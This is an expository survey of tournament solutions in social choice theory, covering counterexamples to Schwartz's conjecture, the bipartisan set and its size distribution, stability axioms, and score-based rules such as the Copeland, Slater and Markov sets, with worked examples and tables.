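For two decades the evidence seemed to support the conjecture. Brandt, Fischer and their co-authors checked every tournament with up to 12 alternatives and, over several months, about 8 billion random ones with up to 50, and found no counterexample. They easily found counterexamples to a related conjecture of Schwartz's with the same methods, though Houy had already refuted that one with a tournament of 11 alternatives.

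Brandt, Chudnovsky and colleagues (2011) then disproved the conjecture in *A counterexample to a conjecture of Schwartz*. They proved that a counterexample with about 10^136 alternatives exists, without constructing it. They first looked for a tournament with two groups, A and B, such that for every chain in either group, some member of the other group beats every alternative in the chain.

Group A has n = 2^15 = 32,768 alternatives and no chain longer than 30. Erdős and Moser's argument shows that such a tournament exists, because in a random tournament of this size the expected number of longer chains is below one. For each chain in A, group B gets a new alternative that beats exactly the members of that chain and loses to the rest of A. The same argument shows that the results within B can be chosen so that no chain there has more than 900 members. Each member of B beats at most 30 members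 of A, so the members of a chain in B together beat at most 27,000. Since A has 32,768 members, at least one of them beats the whole chain.

The final step adds a second copy of this tournament, with groups A′ and B′. All of A′ beats all of A, and all of B′ beats all of B, while A beats B′ and B beats A′. Each copy is then a retentive set. For any v in A, the only alternatives in the second copy that beat v are in A′. Suppose one of them, u, is in the Banks set of the alternatives that beat v. Then u heads a chain of these alternatives to which no other can be added. The chain's members from the first copy all lose to u, so they belong to A, and adding v below them gives a chain in A. Some b in B beats that entire chain, and b also beats everything in A′. So b could be added on top of u's chain, which is a contradiction.

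None of v's serious challengers can therefore come from the second copy, because TEQ lies inside the Banks set. The same argument applies to the other three groups, so the two copies are disjoint retentive sets. Group B may need as many as n^30 = 2^450 alternatives, and two copies give the figure of about 10^136.

A tournament of that size has no practical importance, but a much smaller counterexample soon followed. In *A tournament of order 24 with two disjoint TEQ-retentive sets*, Brandt and Seedig (2013) list every result in a tournament of 24 alternatives. The tournament consists of two copies of a 12-alternative tournament. Each copy has two groups of six, and the four groups beat one another in the same pattern as A, B, A′ and B′. One alternative, for example, loses to six alternatives in its own copy and six in the other, but its three serious challengers are all in its own copy. Both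 copies are minimal retentive sets, so TEQ selects all 24 alternatives.

Brandt and Seedig built their 24-alternative counterexample from a smaller tournament instead of searching tournaments of that size. *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* explains that an exhaustive computer search found a tournament of 13 alternatives in which TEQ excludes a certain alternative, and still excludes it when all the results are reversed. The counterexample consists of two copies of the other 12 alternatives. Dickey and Terzoglou cite a 2016 result by Yang that the conjecture holds for up to 14 alternatives, so the smallest counterexample has between 15 and 24.

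TEQ is therefore not monotonic in general, and it is not guaranteed to lie inside the minimal covering set. All the properties that depend on the conjecture still hold for tournaments with 14 or fewer alternatives. Dickey and Terzoglou add that a tournament of any size has only one minimal retentive set if some alternative loses to at most four others. This condition holds in tournaments with a near-Condorcet winner, but rarely in large tournaments decided by fair coin flips, where even the best alternatives lose many contests.

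### The minimal extending set

The refutation also affected a newer rule, the minimal extending set. Brandt noticed that Dutta's construction works with other tests for outsiders. If an outsider fails only when it loses to every member of S, the smallest acceptable set is the top cycle. If it fails when some member of S covers it, the result is the minimal covering set. Brandt proposed a third test, in which an outsider fails if it is not in the Banks set of S plus that outsider. S is an extending set if every outsider fails this test, and the minimal extending set is the union of all extending sets that contain no smaller extending set. In the six-alternative example, it is again {a, b, d}.

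Brandt conjectured that any two extending sets overlap, as Dutta had proved for covering sets. The minimal extending set would then have been monotonic, stable, and contained in both the Banks set and the minimal covering set. Schwartz's conjecture implies Brandt's. The 2011 counterexample refuted both conjectures, while the 24-alternative tournament refutes only Schwartz's.

Brandt, Harrenstein and Seedig (2014) show in *Minimal Extending Sets in Tournaments* that the minimal extending set is neither monotonic nor stable, and that results among the losers can affect which alternatives win. It lies inside the Banks set, but whether it always lies inside the minimal covering set is unknown. Deciding whether it contains a given alternative is NP-hard. As with TEQ, there seems to be no theorem about its size in large random tournaments.

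All of these failures require a tournament with more than one minimal extending set, and the only such tournaments known in 2014 had about 10^136 alternatives. Brandt, Harrenstein and Seedig conclude that the rule has the properties that fail in these tournaments "for all practical purposes". They see this as a possible criticism of judging rules by the axioms they satisfy, since a rule can violate an axiom even though nobody may ever see an example.

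## The bipartisan set: winners of a two-player game

The minimal covering set leaves out an alternative only if a single winner covers it. The bipartisan set lies inside the minimal covering set and is usually much smaller, because it also leaves out alternatives that lose on average to a suitable mixture of winners. *The Bipartisan Set of a Tournament Game* (Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton, 1993) derived it from a contest between two political parties.

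### The tournament game

Two parties each choose an alternative as their platform without knowing the other's choice. The party whose alternative beats the other's scores 1, and the loser scores −1. If both choose the same alternative, each scores 0.

If there is a Condorcet winner, both parties should name it. Otherwise every alternative loses to some other, so a party that always names the same one is easy to beat and does better to choose at random. A strategy assigns a probability to each alternative. It is optimal if no alternative has a positive expected score against it, and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that an optimal strategy exists. When both parties use one, neither can gain by switching, so the game is in equilibrium. The bipartisan set consists of the alternatives that have positive probability in the equilibrium strategy.

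In the six-alternative example, that strategy plays a, b and d with probability 1/3 each. Against it, a beats b, loses to d and ties with itself, so its expected score is zero. By the same reasoning, b and d also score zero. Alternative c beats d but loses to a and b, so it scores −1/3. Of those three, e beats only a, so it also scores −1/3, and f scores −1. No alternative scores above zero, so the bipartisan set is {a, b, d}.

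The definition works because the optimal strategy is unique, which a parity argument can show. Suppose there were two optimal strategies, and let S contain every alternative that at least one of them plays. The average of the two is also optimal and plays everything in S. Against either original strategy, no alternative in S scores more than zero and the average scores exactly zero, so every member of S must score exactly zero. Both strategies therefore solve the same equations: for each member of S, the weight on the members it beats equals the weight on the members that beat it.

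If there were two different solutions, we could combine them into a nonzero solution, possibly with negative weights, that gives some member a weight of zero. We could scale this solution up until every weight is a whole number, then halve the weights until at least one is odd. In each equation, the weights of all members but one add up to zero with plus or minus signs. Changing signs doesn't affect whether a sum is even, so whichever member we omit, the remaining weights have an even sum. The weights must therefore be all even or all odd. Since one weight is zero, they are all even, which contradicts at least one being odd.

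The same reasoning shows that the equilibrium weights, written as whole numbers in lowest terms, are all odd. For any member, the other members' weights have an even sum. Since each weight is odd, the number of other members must be even, so the bipartisan set always has an odd number of members.

*Probabilities within optimal strategies for tournament games* adds that without a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium never plays any alternative with probability above 1/3. To see why, suppose a party responds to the equilibrium strategy by playing an optimal strategy for the game restricted to the alternatives that beat x. It wins when its opponent picks x, at least breaks even on average when its opponent picks something that beats x, and at worst loses when its opponent picks something x beats. No response to the equilibrium strategy can have a positive expected score, so the probability of x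 is at most the total probability of the alternatives x beats. If x is in the bipartisan set, the alternatives that beat x have the same total probability as those it beats, so x has probability at most 1/3.

### When a mixture does what no single winner can

The bipartisan set lies inside every covering set, including the minimal one. For any covering set S, the game played on S alone has an equilibrium strategy. For any alternative y outside S, some x in S covers y when y is added to S, so x does at least as well as y against every alternative in S. Since x scores at most zero against the equilibrium strategy, so does y. That strategy is therefore also optimal in the full game, and since the full game has only one optimal strategy, the bipartisan set lies inside S.

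The two sets can differ with as few as six alternatives. In one example, alternatives 1 to 5 are arranged in a circle so that each beats the next two, and a sixth beats only 1 and 3.

| Alternative | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 6 | 1, 5 |
| 3 | 4, 5 | 1, 2, 6 |
| 4 | 1, 5, 6 | 2, 3 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 6 | 3, 4 |
| 6 | 1, 3 | 2, 4, 5 |

The equilibrium plays each of the first five alternatives with probability 1/5. Each of them beats two of the five and loses to two, so it scores zero, while 6 beats two and loses to three, so it scores −1/5. The bipartisan set is therefore {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}.

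To cover 6, an alternative would have to beat 6, 1 and 3. Only 2, 4 and 5 beat 6, but 2 loses to 1, and both 4 and 5 lose to 3. The minimal covering set must therefore contain all six alternatives.

The bipartisan set can be found in polynomial time by linear programming. Brandt and colleagues explain that the fast algorithm for the minimal covering set starts from it. The algorithm collects the alternatives outside the current set that no member of it covers, adds the bipartisan set of that group, and repeats until no such alternatives remain. Here a single round adds 6.

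### The exact distribution of its size

Fisher and Reeves (1995), in *Optimal strategies for random tournament games*, found the exact distribution of the bipartisan set's size when fair coins decide every contest. With n alternatives, the set has k members with probability

C(n,k)/2^(n−1) if k is odd,

and never has an even number. For seven alternatives, this gives the following probabilities.

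| Members | Probability | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7/64 | 10.9% |
| 3 | 35/64 | 54.7% |
| 5 | 21/64 | 32.8% |
| 7 | 1/64 | 1.6% |

With seven alternatives, the mean size of the bipartisan set is (7 + 105 + 105 + 7)/64 = 3.5. For any number of alternatives n above one, the mean is n/2.

*The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Brandl, 2016) proves the law by showing that every set with an odd number of members has the same probability, 1/2^(n−1), of being the winner set. The formula follows because there are C(n,k) sets of size k.

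For a set S with an odd number k of members to be the bipartisan set, the game on S alone must have an equilibrium that plays every member. The equations for that game always have a nonzero solution when k is odd, and by the parity argument it is unique up to scaling and contains no zeros. But its weights can be scaled into probabilities only if they all have the same sign. Reversing every result between one group within S and the rest of S flips the signs of that group's weights. When fair coins decide the results, the tournaments before and after the reversal are equally likely, so all sign patterns are equally likely. If we count each pattern together with its opposite, only one of the 2^(k−1) patterns gives all the weights the same sign.

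Each outsider must then have a negative score against the resulting strategy. A score can't be zero, because an odd number of odd weights can't cancel out. Reversing an outsider's results against S flips the sign of its score, so the score is negative with probability 1/2. The n − k outsiders depend on different coins, so all their scores are negative with probability 1/2^(n−k). Multiplying this by 1/2^(k−1) gives 1/2^(n−1).

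As the number of alternatives grows, the share in the bipartisan set concentrates around one half. With 100 alternatives, the set has between 41 and 59 members about 96 percent of the time. With 1,000, it has between 469 and 531 about as often. Scott and Fey point out that the bipartisan set is about half the size of the minimal covering set.

Brandl's proof assumes that reversing all the results between any group of alternatives and the rest does not change a tournament's probability, but the results need not be independent. The Condorcet random model violates the reversal condition when upsets have probability p below 1/2. With three alternatives and p = 0.2, for example, the chance of a cycle is 0.16 instead of 0.25, so the set's average size is 1.32 instead of 1.5. The average of one half therefore describes evenly matched alternatives, and differences in strength can make the rule more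 selective.

### Stability

The average of one half is also the lowest that any stable rule can achieve. A rule is stable if, for any two menus B and C that both contain a set X, it selects X from both menus exactly when it selects X from the combined menu. The top cycle is also stable.

This has two parts. If a committee deletes some of the losers from its menu, the winners must stay the same. And if two committees select the same winners from different menus, the combined menu must have the same winners.

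The bipartisan set is stable because the equilibrium that defines it is unique. If menus B and C have the same bipartisan set X, they also have the same equilibrium, because the equilibrium of each is the equilibrium of the game on X alone. No alternative in B or C has a positive score against this equilibrium, so it is also the equilibrium of the combined menu. Conversely, removing alternatives with zero probability in the equilibrium doesn't change it.

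Stability helps prevent strategic voting. If a stable rule is also monotonic, no voter can misreport a ranking to get a different winner set in which they find every member of the new set at least as good as every member of the old one.

### Why a stable rule keeps at least half

Brandt, Brill, Seedig and Suksompong connect stability to the size of the winner set in *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions*. They reverse all of the results of one alternative, x, and leave every other result unchanged. They prove that if a stable rule excludes x before the reversal, it must select x afterward.

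In the six-alternative example, f loses every contest, so reversing its contests makes it a Condorcet winner. Alternative c beats d, e and f and loses to a and b. If c's contests are reversed instead, c beats only a and b, and the bipartisan set changes from {a, b, d} to {b, c, d}.

To prove the claim, suppose a stable rule leaves x out both before and after the reversal. Make two copies, L and R, of the tournament among the other alternatives. Divide L into L₁, whose members beat x in the original tournament, and L₂, whose members lose to x. Divide R into R₁ and R₂ in the same way. Then set the results between the copies as follows:

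- L₁ beats R₂, and R₂ beats L₂.
- L₂ beats R₁, and R₁ beats L₁.

Now add a single member of R to L. If it comes from R₂, it loses to L₁ and beats L₂, just as x did originally. If it comes from R₁, it beats L₁ and loses to L₂, just as x did after the reversal. The rule doesn't select it in either case, so by stability the winners are the same as from L alone. This is true for every member of R, so merging all these menus into the full tournament also gives the same winners, all of them in L. But adding members of L to R in the same way shows that the winners are all in R, which is a contradiction because the winner set can't be empty. The 24-alternative counterexample to Schwartz's conjecture uses the same construction.

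For any alternative x, reversing all of x's contests pairs each tournament on n labeled alternatives with another. A stable rule selects x in at least one tournament of each pair, and so in at least half of all tournaments. Since this holds for every alternative, the average winner set has at least n/2 members. With three alternatives, six of the eight tournaments have a Condorcet winner and the other two are cycles. In a cycle, any rule must select all three alternatives, so a stable rule that selects only the Condorcet winner in the other six tournaments selects an average of exactly 1.5 alternatives.

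The bipartisan set meets the bound exactly for every n above one. An alternative x belongs to it when the equilibrium strategy for the remaining alternatives puts more than half of its weight on those that x beats. Reversing all of x's results swaps the weight on alternatives that x beats with the weight on alternatives that beat x. These two weights can't be equal, because their total is odd when the strategy is written in whole numbers in lowest terms. So x belongs to the bipartisan set in exactly one of the two tournaments, the original or the reversed one, a property that Brandt, Brill, Seedig and Suksompong call local reversal symmetry.

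So no stable rule selects fewer alternatives on average than the bipartisan set, for any n, and no other stable rule always selects a subset of it. The bound is an average over all tournaments, weighted equally, so it doesn't rule out a stable rule that is much more selective when tournaments with a clear favorite are common. But a rule that selects fewer than half of the alternatives on average when fair coins decide every comparison, as some score-based rules do, can't be stable.

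### The axioms that single it out

Other stable rules might also keep exactly half of the alternatives on average. *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* proves that the bipartisan set is the only tournament solution that satisfies local reversal symmetry together with stability, monotonicity, regularity and composition-consistency. Regularity requires the rule to select all alternatives when they all have the same number of wins.

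Composition-consistency concerns groups of alternatives that have the same results against every alternative outside the group. In the six-alternative example, b and c form such a group because both lose to a and beat d, e and f. Another group is d and e, which both beat a and f and lose to b and c. A composition-consistent rule first treats each group as a single alternative, then selects the best members of the winning groups. Here a, {b, c} and {d, e} form a cycle, and all three beat f. Since b beats c and d beats e, the rule must select a, b and d if it excludes f at the first stage. Adding near-copies of an alternative therefore cannot change which groups win.

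The proof only has to consider tournaments in which the bipartisan set leaves out a single alternative, x, because stable rules with local reversal symmetry are identical if they agree on these tournaments. It replaces each alternative other than x with a group of similar ones, equal in number to that alternative's equilibrium weight. Because the weights are odd, each group can be arranged so that all its members have the same number of wins within it. The alternatives other than x then all have the same number of wins among themselves, and x loses to more than half of them. By monotonicity, it is enough to show that a rule satisfying the axioms leaves x out when x loses to only one more alternative than it beats.

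Suppose we add a new alternative z that loses to x and to everything x beats, and beats everything that beats x. All alternatives now have equally many wins, so by regularity the rule selects them all. If we then reverse z's results, the rule leaves z out by local reversal symmetry. Now x and z have the same results against everyone else, but z beats x. If the rule selected x, it would still select x if we changed that one result so that x beat z. But x would then be in exactly the position z was in when the rule left z out. So the rule must leave x out, and by stability it still does when we remove z.

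An equivalent result, which avoids the new axiom of local reversal symmetry, is that the bipartisan set is the unique most selective rule on average among those that satisfy the other four axioms. Brandt, Brill, Seedig and Suksompong concede that regularity has less normative appeal than the other axioms, and it is unclear whether the theorem needs regularity or composition-consistency. Their computer experiments found no other stable, monotonic rule with local reversal symmetry for up to seven alternatives. The theorem does need monotonicity, because applying the bipartisan set to a tournament with all its results reversed gives a rule that satisfies the other four axioms but selects a Condorcet loser whenever there is one.

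### What speaks against the rule

If a thousand alternatives are evenly matched, the rule leaves about 500, or half of them, which is still a long list for a group that needs one decision. Applying the rule again to the winners removes none of them, because deleting losers doesn't change the result.

The equilibrium probabilities don't measure how strong the alternatives are, so they are a poor basis for narrowing the list further. In the six-alternative circle example, alternative 2 has three wins and alternative 1 has only two, yet both have probability 1/5. Brandt and colleagues cite Laslier's result that selecting only the alternatives with the highest probability violates monotonicity, so an alternative could stop being selected because it won an additional comparison. A 3–2 win also counts the same as a unanimous one in this game, unlike in lotteries built on majority margins.

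Another objection is that the bipartisan set and the Banks set can have no alternatives in common. Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton asked in 1995 whether the two always overlap. The question stayed open until 2023, when *The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint* presented a tournament of 36 alternatives in which nine form the bipartisan set and the other 27 form the Banks set.

The nine form three cycles of three, and the cycles beat one another in a circle. Each of the nine beats four of the other eight, so each scores zero against a strategy that plays all nine with equal probability. The nine contain 27 chains of four to which no other member can be added. For each chain, one of the 27 outsiders beats all four members and loses to the other five of the nine. Every outsider therefore scores −1/9 against this strategy, which makes the nine the bipartisan set.

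Keeping the nine out of the Banks set is harder, because a chain headed by one of them may also include outsiders. The construction arranges the results among the outsiders so that for every such chain, some alternative beats all its members. Because the tournament is symmetric, it is enough to check one of the nine. The same symmetry makes the 27 outsiders interchangeable, and since the Banks set can't be empty, it contains all of them.

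If voters in this tournament look ahead, no amendment agenda can produce a member of the bipartisan set. The tournament equilibrium set and the minimal extending set lie inside the Banks set, so they also share no member with the bipartisan set. But the example counts at least as much against the Banks set, because its members have 17 wins each and those of the bipartisan set have 19. The example is also unusual. The smallest tournament in which the Banks and bipartisan sets are disjoint has between 11 and 36 alternatives, and in almost all large tournaments whose pairwise results are decided by fair coin flips, the Banks set includes every alternative and therefore contains the bipartisan set.

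## The Copeland, Slater and Markov sets: winners by score

When fair coins decide every contest, most of the rules covered so far select every alternative in nearly all large tournaments, and the bipartisan set still keeps about half. The Copeland set selects the alternatives with the most wins, like a sports league that ranks teams by wins. The Slater and Markov sets also use numerical scores, and all three tend to leave very few winners. With fair coins, though, the winner is determined by luck and is barely ahead of the runner-up.

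### Three ways to keep score

The Copeland set, which contains the alternatives with the most wins, is {b} in the six-alternative example. Finding it takes a single pass through the pairwise results. Brandt and colleagues point out that the Copeland winners are also the alternatives that need the fewest reversed results to become Condorcet winners, which beat every other alternative.

Slater's rule (1961) selects the rankings that reverse the fewest results of the tournament, and the Slater set contains the top alternative of each of these rankings. In the example, the ranking a, b, c, d, e, f reverses two results, the wins of d and e over a. The ranking b, c, d, e, a, f also reverses two, the wins of a over b and c. No ranking reverses fewer than two, because every ranking must break both the cycle a, b, d and the cycle a, c, e, which have no contest in common. Every ranking with c, d, e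 or f on top reverses at least three results, so the Slater set is {a, b}.

The Slater set is hard to compute when there are many alternatives. In 2006 and 2007, three groups independently solved a long-standing open problem by proving that finding the best ranking of a tournament is NP-hard. Brandt and colleagues report that deciding whether an alternative x is in the Slater set remains NP-hard even with only 13 voters. It isn't known whether this question belongs to NP, since a ranking with x on top does not prove that no other ranking reverses fewer results. Fast algorithms can get as close as desired to the minimum number of reversals, but a nearly optimal ranking may have the wrong alternative on top.

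Laslier's Markov set comes from a game of table tennis in which the winner stays at the table and plays a randomly drawn opponent. The set contains the players who hold the table for the largest share of the time over a long session. In the example, the players' shares are as follows.

| Alternative | Wins | Share of time at the table |
|---|---|---|
| b | 4 | 37.5% |
| a | 3 | 25.0% |
| d | 3 | 16.7% |
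| c | 3 | 12.5% |
| e | 2 | 8.3% |
| f | 0 | 0% |

The Markov set is therefore {b}. Alternatives a, c and d have three wins each, but a is the current winner for twice as large a share of the time as c because it is the only one that beats b. Computing these shares takes about as long as multiplying two matrices, as does computing the uncovered set. Edmund Landau proposed scoring chess players through relative comparisons in 1895. Malinovsky (2026), in *Extreme Score Distributions in Countable-Outcome Round-Robin Tournaments of Equally Strong Players*, cites an observation that the same idea is central to PageRank, Google's original search algorithm.

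### Why these rules do not select everybody

As Fey points out, the Copeland set includes every alternative only if they all have the same number of wins. This is impossible when the number of alternatives, n, is even, because the average number of wins, (n − 1)/2, is then not a whole number. When n is odd, it is possible but rare. If a fair coin toss decides each pairwise comparison, all scores are equal in 2.3 percent of tournaments on five alternatives and 0.13 percent on seven, and the probability tends to zero as n grows.

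The same condition applies to the other two rules. A Slater winner x is the top alternative in a ranking that reverses as few results as possible. Moving x to the bottom would reverse its wins instead of its losses, so x must have at least as many wins as losses. If the Slater set included every alternative, each would therefore win at least half of its contests, which is possible only if all scores are equal. For the same reason, the Slater set excludes every alternative with a below-average score, or nearly half of the alternatives in a large random tournament.

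For the Markov set, suppose all players held the table equally often. A player takes the table from those it beats and gives it up to those it loses to. Each player would take the table as often as it gave it up only if every player had as many wins as losses.

### How often the top score is unique

In a large random tournament, the Copeland set almost always excludes every alternative but one. The gambling theorist Richard Epstein stated this without proof in 1967, and a survey still listed the problem as open in 1984. In *On Round-Robin Tournaments with a Unique Maximum Score*, Malinovsky and Moon (2022) proved that if independent fair coins decide all the contests, the probability that exactly one alternative has the highest score tends to 1 as the number of alternatives n tends to infinity.

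Their proof uses a threshold high enough that few alternatives exceed it but low enough that at least one does. With a million alternatives, for example, the average score is about 500,000 and the standard deviation is 500. On average, about 5.4 alternatives have more than 502,200 wins. If the scores were independent, the probability that no alternative exceeds this threshold would be about e^(−5.4), or 0.5 percent. The scores are dependent, because one alternative's win is another's loss, but an inequality that Huber proved in 1963 shows that the true probability is no higher.

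The other step is to count ties above the threshold. The expected number of tied pairs there is about 0.07, because the few alternatives above the threshold are spread over several hundred possible scores. So the top score is unique with probability at least about 92 percent. As n grows, one can raise the threshold so that the expected number of alternatives above it goes to infinity while the expected number of tied pairs goes to zero.

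The probability that the top score is unique converges slowly to 1. Malinovsky and Moon give exact values of 0.5 for four alternatives, 0.627 for six, 0.581 for seven and 0.605 for ten. In their simulations with 50 alternatives, the top score was unique in 73 percent of tournaments. At that size, the uncovered set almost always contains every alternative.

*Distinct Extreme Scores in Random Round-Robin Tournaments* (Malinovsky, 2026) extends the theorem to more of the leaders. It shows that the k highest scores are all different with high probability as long as k grows more slowly than (n/log n)^(1/4). That bound is about 3.5 for a thousand alternatives and 16 for a million, so the guarantee covers only a short list at the top. Further down, ties are unavoidable, because a thousand alternatives share roughly a hundred different scores.

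### The size of the lead

Fey warns against treating the Copeland set's escape as proof of its superiority, because the winner's lead is tiny compared with n. With fair coins, each score has a mean of (n − 1)/2 and a standard deviation of about √n/2. Huber showed that the highest score is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, which comes to

√(n log n/2)

wins. This is small next to n, so nearly everything about the winner's record is average. Fey's statement is that for every constant c > 0, however small, the probability that the highest score exceeds the second highest by less than cn tends to 1. (A misprint in the working paper has this probability tending to zero.)

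A more precise estimate follows from Malinovsky (2022), in *On the distribution of winners' scores in a round-robin tournament*. Near the top, the number of alternatives above a given score approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of rare events. Its mean falls by a factor of e each time the score rises by

√(n/(8 log n)),

and this is also the winner's expected lead over the runner-up. The expected gap between second and third is half as large. In the next table, the scores and leads come from these limit formulas and the last column from Malinovsky and Moon's simulations.

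| Alternatives | Average score | Expected top score | Expected lead | Top score unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.5 | 62 | 1.6 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 499.5 | 551 | 4.3 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 4,999.5 | 5,193 | 12 | 95% |

The winner's lead over the runner-up grows in number of wins, which is why ties become rare, but it shrinks as a share of the contests. With a thousand alternatives, the winner wins about 55 percent of its contests, and the runner-up's share is less than half a percentage point lower. In roughly half of such tournaments, the lead is three wins or fewer, so the winner would no longer lead alone if it lost three more of its 999 contests.

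The Slater winner is at the top of the ranking that agrees with the most contest results, but this ranking is also only slightly better than the rest. When fair coins decide the contests, any fixed ranking agrees with about half of the results. Although there are n! rankings to choose from, a standard bound on coin tosses shows that with a thousand alternatives, even the best ranking almost certainly agrees with no more than 58 percent of the results.

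### Is it a merit to pick a lucky winner?

If the results are noisy measurements of quality, as in sport, then fair coin flips correspond to alternatives of equal quality. Replaying the season would almost certainly produce a different winner. Keeping all thousand alternatives therefore reflects the data more accurately than naming one, which implies a precision that the data don't support.

Majority votes are different, because the results record what the group prefers. A committee that prefers x to 551 of the other alternatives, and y to 547, has given x slightly more support. The committee could reasonably use this difference to decide instead of drawing lots, but it would be hard to convince y's supporters that they lost for a strong reason. Fey similarly argues that in a large tournament it is unpersuasive to claim that the top scorer is significantly better than the runner-up.

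The small size of the Copeland set under fair coins is therefore little evidence in its favor. A better argument comes from tournaments in which the alternatives differ in strength. With 100 alternatives under the Condorcet random model and an upset probability of 0.4, the strongest alternative wins about 59 comparisons on average and the weakest about 40, while luck adds or subtracts about five. The uncovered set almost always includes all 100. By a normal approximation, the top scorer comes from the stronger half more than 99 percent of the time, although it is the strongest alternative in only about one tournament in ten. The scores therefore contain information about strength that the uncovered set does not use, enough to avoid weak alternatives but usually not enough to identify the strongest.

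In Seedig's simulated elections too, the three score-based sets were smaller than all the others.

### How irrelevant alternatives change the scores

An alternative's score depends on which others are in the tournament, including those with no chance of winning. Suppose a beats b, b beats d, and d beats a. Each has one win, and the Copeland, Slater and Markov sets each contain all three alternatives. Now add c, a slightly worse copy of b. Like b, it loses to a and beats d, but it also loses to b. Alternatives a and b now have two wins each, while c and d have one.

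The Copeland set is then {a, b}, and the Slater and Markov sets are {a}. Alternative d drops out only because its opponents include two versions of the same thing. A composition-consistent rule, such as the Banks set or the minimal covering set, keeps a, b and d. The Copeland rule also doesn't settle in one step, because applying it again to a and b leaves only a.

With a few more alternatives, the score-based rules can select a winner that other rules reject. In *Bounds on the disparity and separation of tournament solutions*, Brandt, Dau and Seedig (2015) generated every tournament on up to ten alternatives, about ten million when relabeled copies count as one, and computed the winner sets for each. For each pair of rules, they looked for the smallest tournament in which the winner sets differ and the smallest in which they have no member in common.

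A tournament of eight alternatives is enough to separate the Copeland set from the minimal covering set.

| Alternative | Beats | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| a | b, c, d, e | 4 |
| b | c, d, e, g, h | 5 |
| c | d, f, g, h | 4 |
| d | e, f, g, h | 4 |
| e | c, f, g, h | 4 |
| f | a, b, g, h | 4 |
| g | a, h | 2 |
| h | a | 1 |

Alternative b is the only Copeland winner and the only Markov winner, but it is not in the minimal covering set, {a, c, d, e, f}. Among these five and b, a covers b, because a beats b and also beats c, d and e, the only alternatives b beats there. In the full tournament a does not cover b, but only because b beats the two weakest alternatives, g and h, which both beat a. These two also account for two of b's five wins. Without them, a would have four wins and b three, and a would be the Copeland winner. Deleting two losers can therefore change the Copeland winner, whereas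 deleting alternatives outside the minimal covering set never changes that set.

This table shows the smallest number of alternatives at which each score-based set can share no members with another set. A range means the exact number is unknown.

| | Minimal covering set | Bipartisan set | Banks set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland set | 8 | 8 | 13 |
| Slater set | 8 | 8 | 11 to 14 |
| Markov set | 8 | 8 | 11 to 15 |

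The Slater set can also be disjoint from either the Copeland set or the Markov set in tournaments with six alternatives, and the Copeland and Markov sets can be disjoint from each other in tournaments with eight. All three always lie inside the uncovered set, so none can be disjoint from it. The search also found the first known tournament in which the Banks set and the bipartisan set each contain an alternative that the other lacks, and this tournament has eight alternatives.

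The smallest tournament in which the Copeland and Banks sets are disjoint has 13 alternatives. Tournaments of this size are too large for the search, but Hudry (1999) proved the result in *A smallest tournament for which the Banks set and the Copeland set are disjoint*.

The seven-alternative tournament that separated the Banks set from the uncovered set can be extended to one of 13 in which the Copeland and Banks sets are disjoint. In the original, a, b and c beat one another in a cycle and all beat d, while d beats only e, f and g. Replacing each of e, f and g with three near-copies gives d nine wins. Alternatives a, b and c have eight each, because each beats only two of the three groups of copies. The copies have at most six. So d is the sole Copeland winner, while the Banks set is still {a, b, c}.

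### Moulin's objection and Fey's reply

The same tournament illustrates an objection that Moulin raised in 1986. Its uncovered set is {a, b, c, d}. Within this set, d loses to each of the other three, and the top cycle is {a, b, c}. The Copeland rule still chooses d because it beats nine covered alternatives, which are not serious candidates. Moulin argued that a rule that can do this can make poor choices.

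Fey replies that such cases are rare in large random tournaments. Moulin's standard, the top cycle of the uncovered set, always contains the iterated uncovered set. When a fair coin decides each pairwise contest, the iterated uncovered set includes every alternative in almost all large tournaments, and Moulin's set then includes the Copeland winner. The minimal covering set and the Banks set also include every alternative in almost all of these tournaments.

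This reply works only because the standard no longer excludes anything, so it does not show that the Copeland winner is a good choice. It also depends on fair coins, which almost never produce groups of near-copies when there are many alternatives. But political parties can run several similar candidates, and a committee can receive several versions of one proposal. In those settings, anyone who can add weak alternatives may be able to decide which strong alternative has the most wins.

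## Tournaments produced by voters: simulations, spatial models and real elections

Majority votes produce more orderly tournaments than separate fair coin flips for each pair of alternatives, even when the voters' rankings are completely random. This is because each voter ranks all the alternatives together. A voter who moves a to the top of the ballot supports a in all n − 1 of its contests, so an alternative that does well against one rival tends to do well against the others.

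In *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting*, Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues computed the smallest number of voters that could have produced a given tournament. They generated 30 tournaments on 21 alternatives from each of several models. Tournaments with each pairwise result decided by a coin flip needed five voters on average. Those from 51 random rankings needed about 4.5, and those from 51 voters who ranked random points by distance needed 2.9.

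### Random rankings

The usual starting point is impartial culture, a model in which each voter independently picks one of the n! possible rankings, all equally likely. Such a voter ranks a above both b and c, or below both, with probability 2/3, and between them with probability 1/3. The voter's choices in a's contests with b and c therefore agree about a twice as often as they disagree, whereas independent fair coin flips would agree only half the time.

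This link remains when many voters add up their votes. As the electorate grows, *Gaussian Bounds for Noise Correlation of Functions* explains, the suitably scaled margins approach normal random variables. Two of a's margins have correlation 1/3, and the margins of two contests with no alternative in common are uncorrelated. A simple recipe reproduces these correlations. Give each alternative a strength U and each pair a noise term W, all independent and standard normal, and let a beat b if

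U_a − U_b + W_ab > 0.

The voters have no shared reason to prefer one alternative to another. An alternative is strong or weak only by chance, but its strength affects all of its contests at once.

The recipe also gives the chance of a Condorcet winner, shown in the last column. An alternative of strength u beats a random rival with probability Φ(u/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. It beats all n − 1 rivals with the (n − 1)th power of that probability, and the chance of a Condorcet winner is n times the average of this power over u.

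| Alternatives | Condorcet winner, fair coins | Condorcet winner, many random rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 91% |
| 10 | 2% | 51% |
| 30 | 0.000006% | 24% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 9% |

*Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) traces a single integral for this limit to work by Ruben, Niemi and Weisberg, and May. In its test with three candidates, the limit is very accurate for modest-sized electorates with an odd number of voters. Electorates with an even number have a Condorcet winner noticeably less often, because some majority votes end in ties.

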